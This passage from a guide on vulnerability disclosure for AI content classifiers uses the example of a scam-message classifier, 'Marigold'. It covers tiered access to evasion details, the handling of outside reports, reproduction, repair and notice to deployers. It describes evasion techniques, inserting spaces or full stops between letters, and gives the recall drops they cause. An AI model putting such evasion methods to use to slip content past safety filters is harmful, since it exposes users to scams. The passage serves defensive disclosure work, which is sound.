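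If the weakness is little known and a repair is close, the provider should tell deployers first and publish the entry when the repair is available. It should set a publication date in advance so that a slow repair doesn't delay the entry indefinitely. If people are already exploiting the weakness, waiting protects nothing except perhaps the provider's reputation. CERT/CC treats active exploitation as a strong reason to disclose sooner, and notes that other people can find what one person has found.

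### Three levels of access

Longpre and colleagues designed their system to send public information to incident databases and full technical details to developers. A provider could extend this to three levels.

| Level | Who has access | What it contains | Example for Marigold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Evasion class, versions, language, threshold, measured size, remedy and date | "Added spaces lower recall from 93% to 57%, or to 86% with normalization" |
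| Test details | Deployers and auditors who have agreed to keep them confidential | How the tester altered the texts, where the texts came from, results at other thresholds, and details of the remaining gap | The rule for choosing which words to space out, and recall by message length |
| Restricted | A few of the provider's testers, and an auditor where necessary | Altered messages that pass the current version | The 56 messages that passed after normalization |

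The public level is enough for a buyer to compare products and for a deployer to decide whether the weakness matters. An auditor needs the second level to repeat the measurement but seldom needs the third, because new messages altered by the same rule are a better check than the provider's own, which may be in the classifier's training data.

The provider has to keep the restricted examples to test whether a later version has fixed the problem. But a collection of messages that get past the classifier is also worth stealing. Longpre and colleagues name this risk for any central store of flaws, so their own system keeps no copies of reports by default. CERT/CC adds that a secret is more likely to leak the more people know it and the longer they have to keep it. The restricted level should therefore have few readers, and messages that no longer get past the classifier can move down to the second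 level.

The middle level works well for a provider with fifty corporate customers. If anyone with a payment card can become a customer within minutes, a confidentiality agreement offers little protection, and the provider may want to check who is asking before it shares the test details. If anyone can download the classifier, as with Prompt Guard, outsiders can run the same test themselves. Withholding the test details then mostly inconveniences honest users, though the provider still doesn't need to share messages that get past the classifier.

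### How to handle a report from outside

Suppose someone tells Marigold's provider that scam messages get through when the sender puts full stops between the letters of certain words, and attaches 20 examples. With small changes, the provider can follow the sequence CERT/CC sets out for handling a software vulnerability: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

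When a report arrives, the provider confirms receipt, gives the report a number and tells the reporter when to expect an answer. BSA, a trade association of software companies, also recommends keeping reporters informed about the status of validation and repair. The provider should ask for the date of the test, the classifier version if the reporter knows it, the threshold, the language and whether the reporter has already told anyone else. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this last detail to set priorities, but only two forms in the survey, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked for it. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Without that option, a moderator who fears trouble with an employer may say nothing, so it is worth offering even though it makes follow-up questions harder.

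CERT/CC advises recipients to assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a problem means well. A tester who sends altered scam messages through a live service can look much like a scammer, and a provider that immediately suspends the account may receive no further reports.

**Reproduction.** The provider first sends the 20 messages through the version that the reporter used. If they no longer get through, the reporter may still have been right, because a hosted model may have changed in the meantime. The reporter attached only messages that got through, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is. To measure that, the provider has to put full stops into its own 400 scam messages. If Marigold catches 284 of them, recall is 71%, which is 22 percentage points lower than on the intact messages.

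Few outsiders have 400 labelled scam messages, so the provider should not demand a measured rate before it accepts a report. Organisers of a public testing event at the DEF CON 32 security conference asked for statistically valid reports, but they also gave participants model cards and a platform for preparing the evidence. An independent panel settled disputes, according to Longpre and colleagues. A provider that wants better evidence from outsiders could offer a similar testing platform.

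**Repair.** Marigold's normalization rejoins letters separated by spaces, so the simplest repair is to make it remove full stops as well. That rule would also change abbreviations such as "U.S.A." and "e.g.", so the provider has to test it on ordinary messages that contain them. The provider should also repeat the test with added spaces, in case the new rule interferes with the old one. Marigold's developers should try to break the new rule themselves, as Vassilev and colleagues recommend. It also makes sense for the reporter to help confirm the fix, as in CERT/CC's scheme, because the reporter has already found one gap the provider missed.

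If no acceptable repair exists, the provider still writes the entry and suggests a workaround, such as human review of messages with many full stops inside words.

**Notice to deployers.** The provider of a hosted classifier can install the repair for everyone, but customers need to know the date because their scores may change. If the classifier is downloadable, the repair has no effect until each deployer installs it, so the notice should list the affected versions and include steps to take in the meantime. Old versions can stay in use after a new release, and the first Prompt Guard is still being downloaded.

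Other providers may have the same weakness, especially if they use the same tokenizer. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that route reports by tag. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with one of its models. Tags for evasion classes and tokenizers would extend this to Marigold's case. Each recipient would still have to run its own test, as CERT/CC notes for software, because two classifiers that split a word the same way can score it differently.

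Full stops inside words are a different change from added spaces, so the provider gives them their own entry, with recall before and after the repair, the new false positive rate and the date. The provider credits the reporter if the reporter wishes. It keeps the old figures on record with the version they describe, because some deployers will still be running that version. The entry for added spaces also needs new figures, because the repair changed the normalization rule, which is one of that entry's retest triggers. The provider adds the 20 messages from the report to the restricted test set and runs them against every later version.
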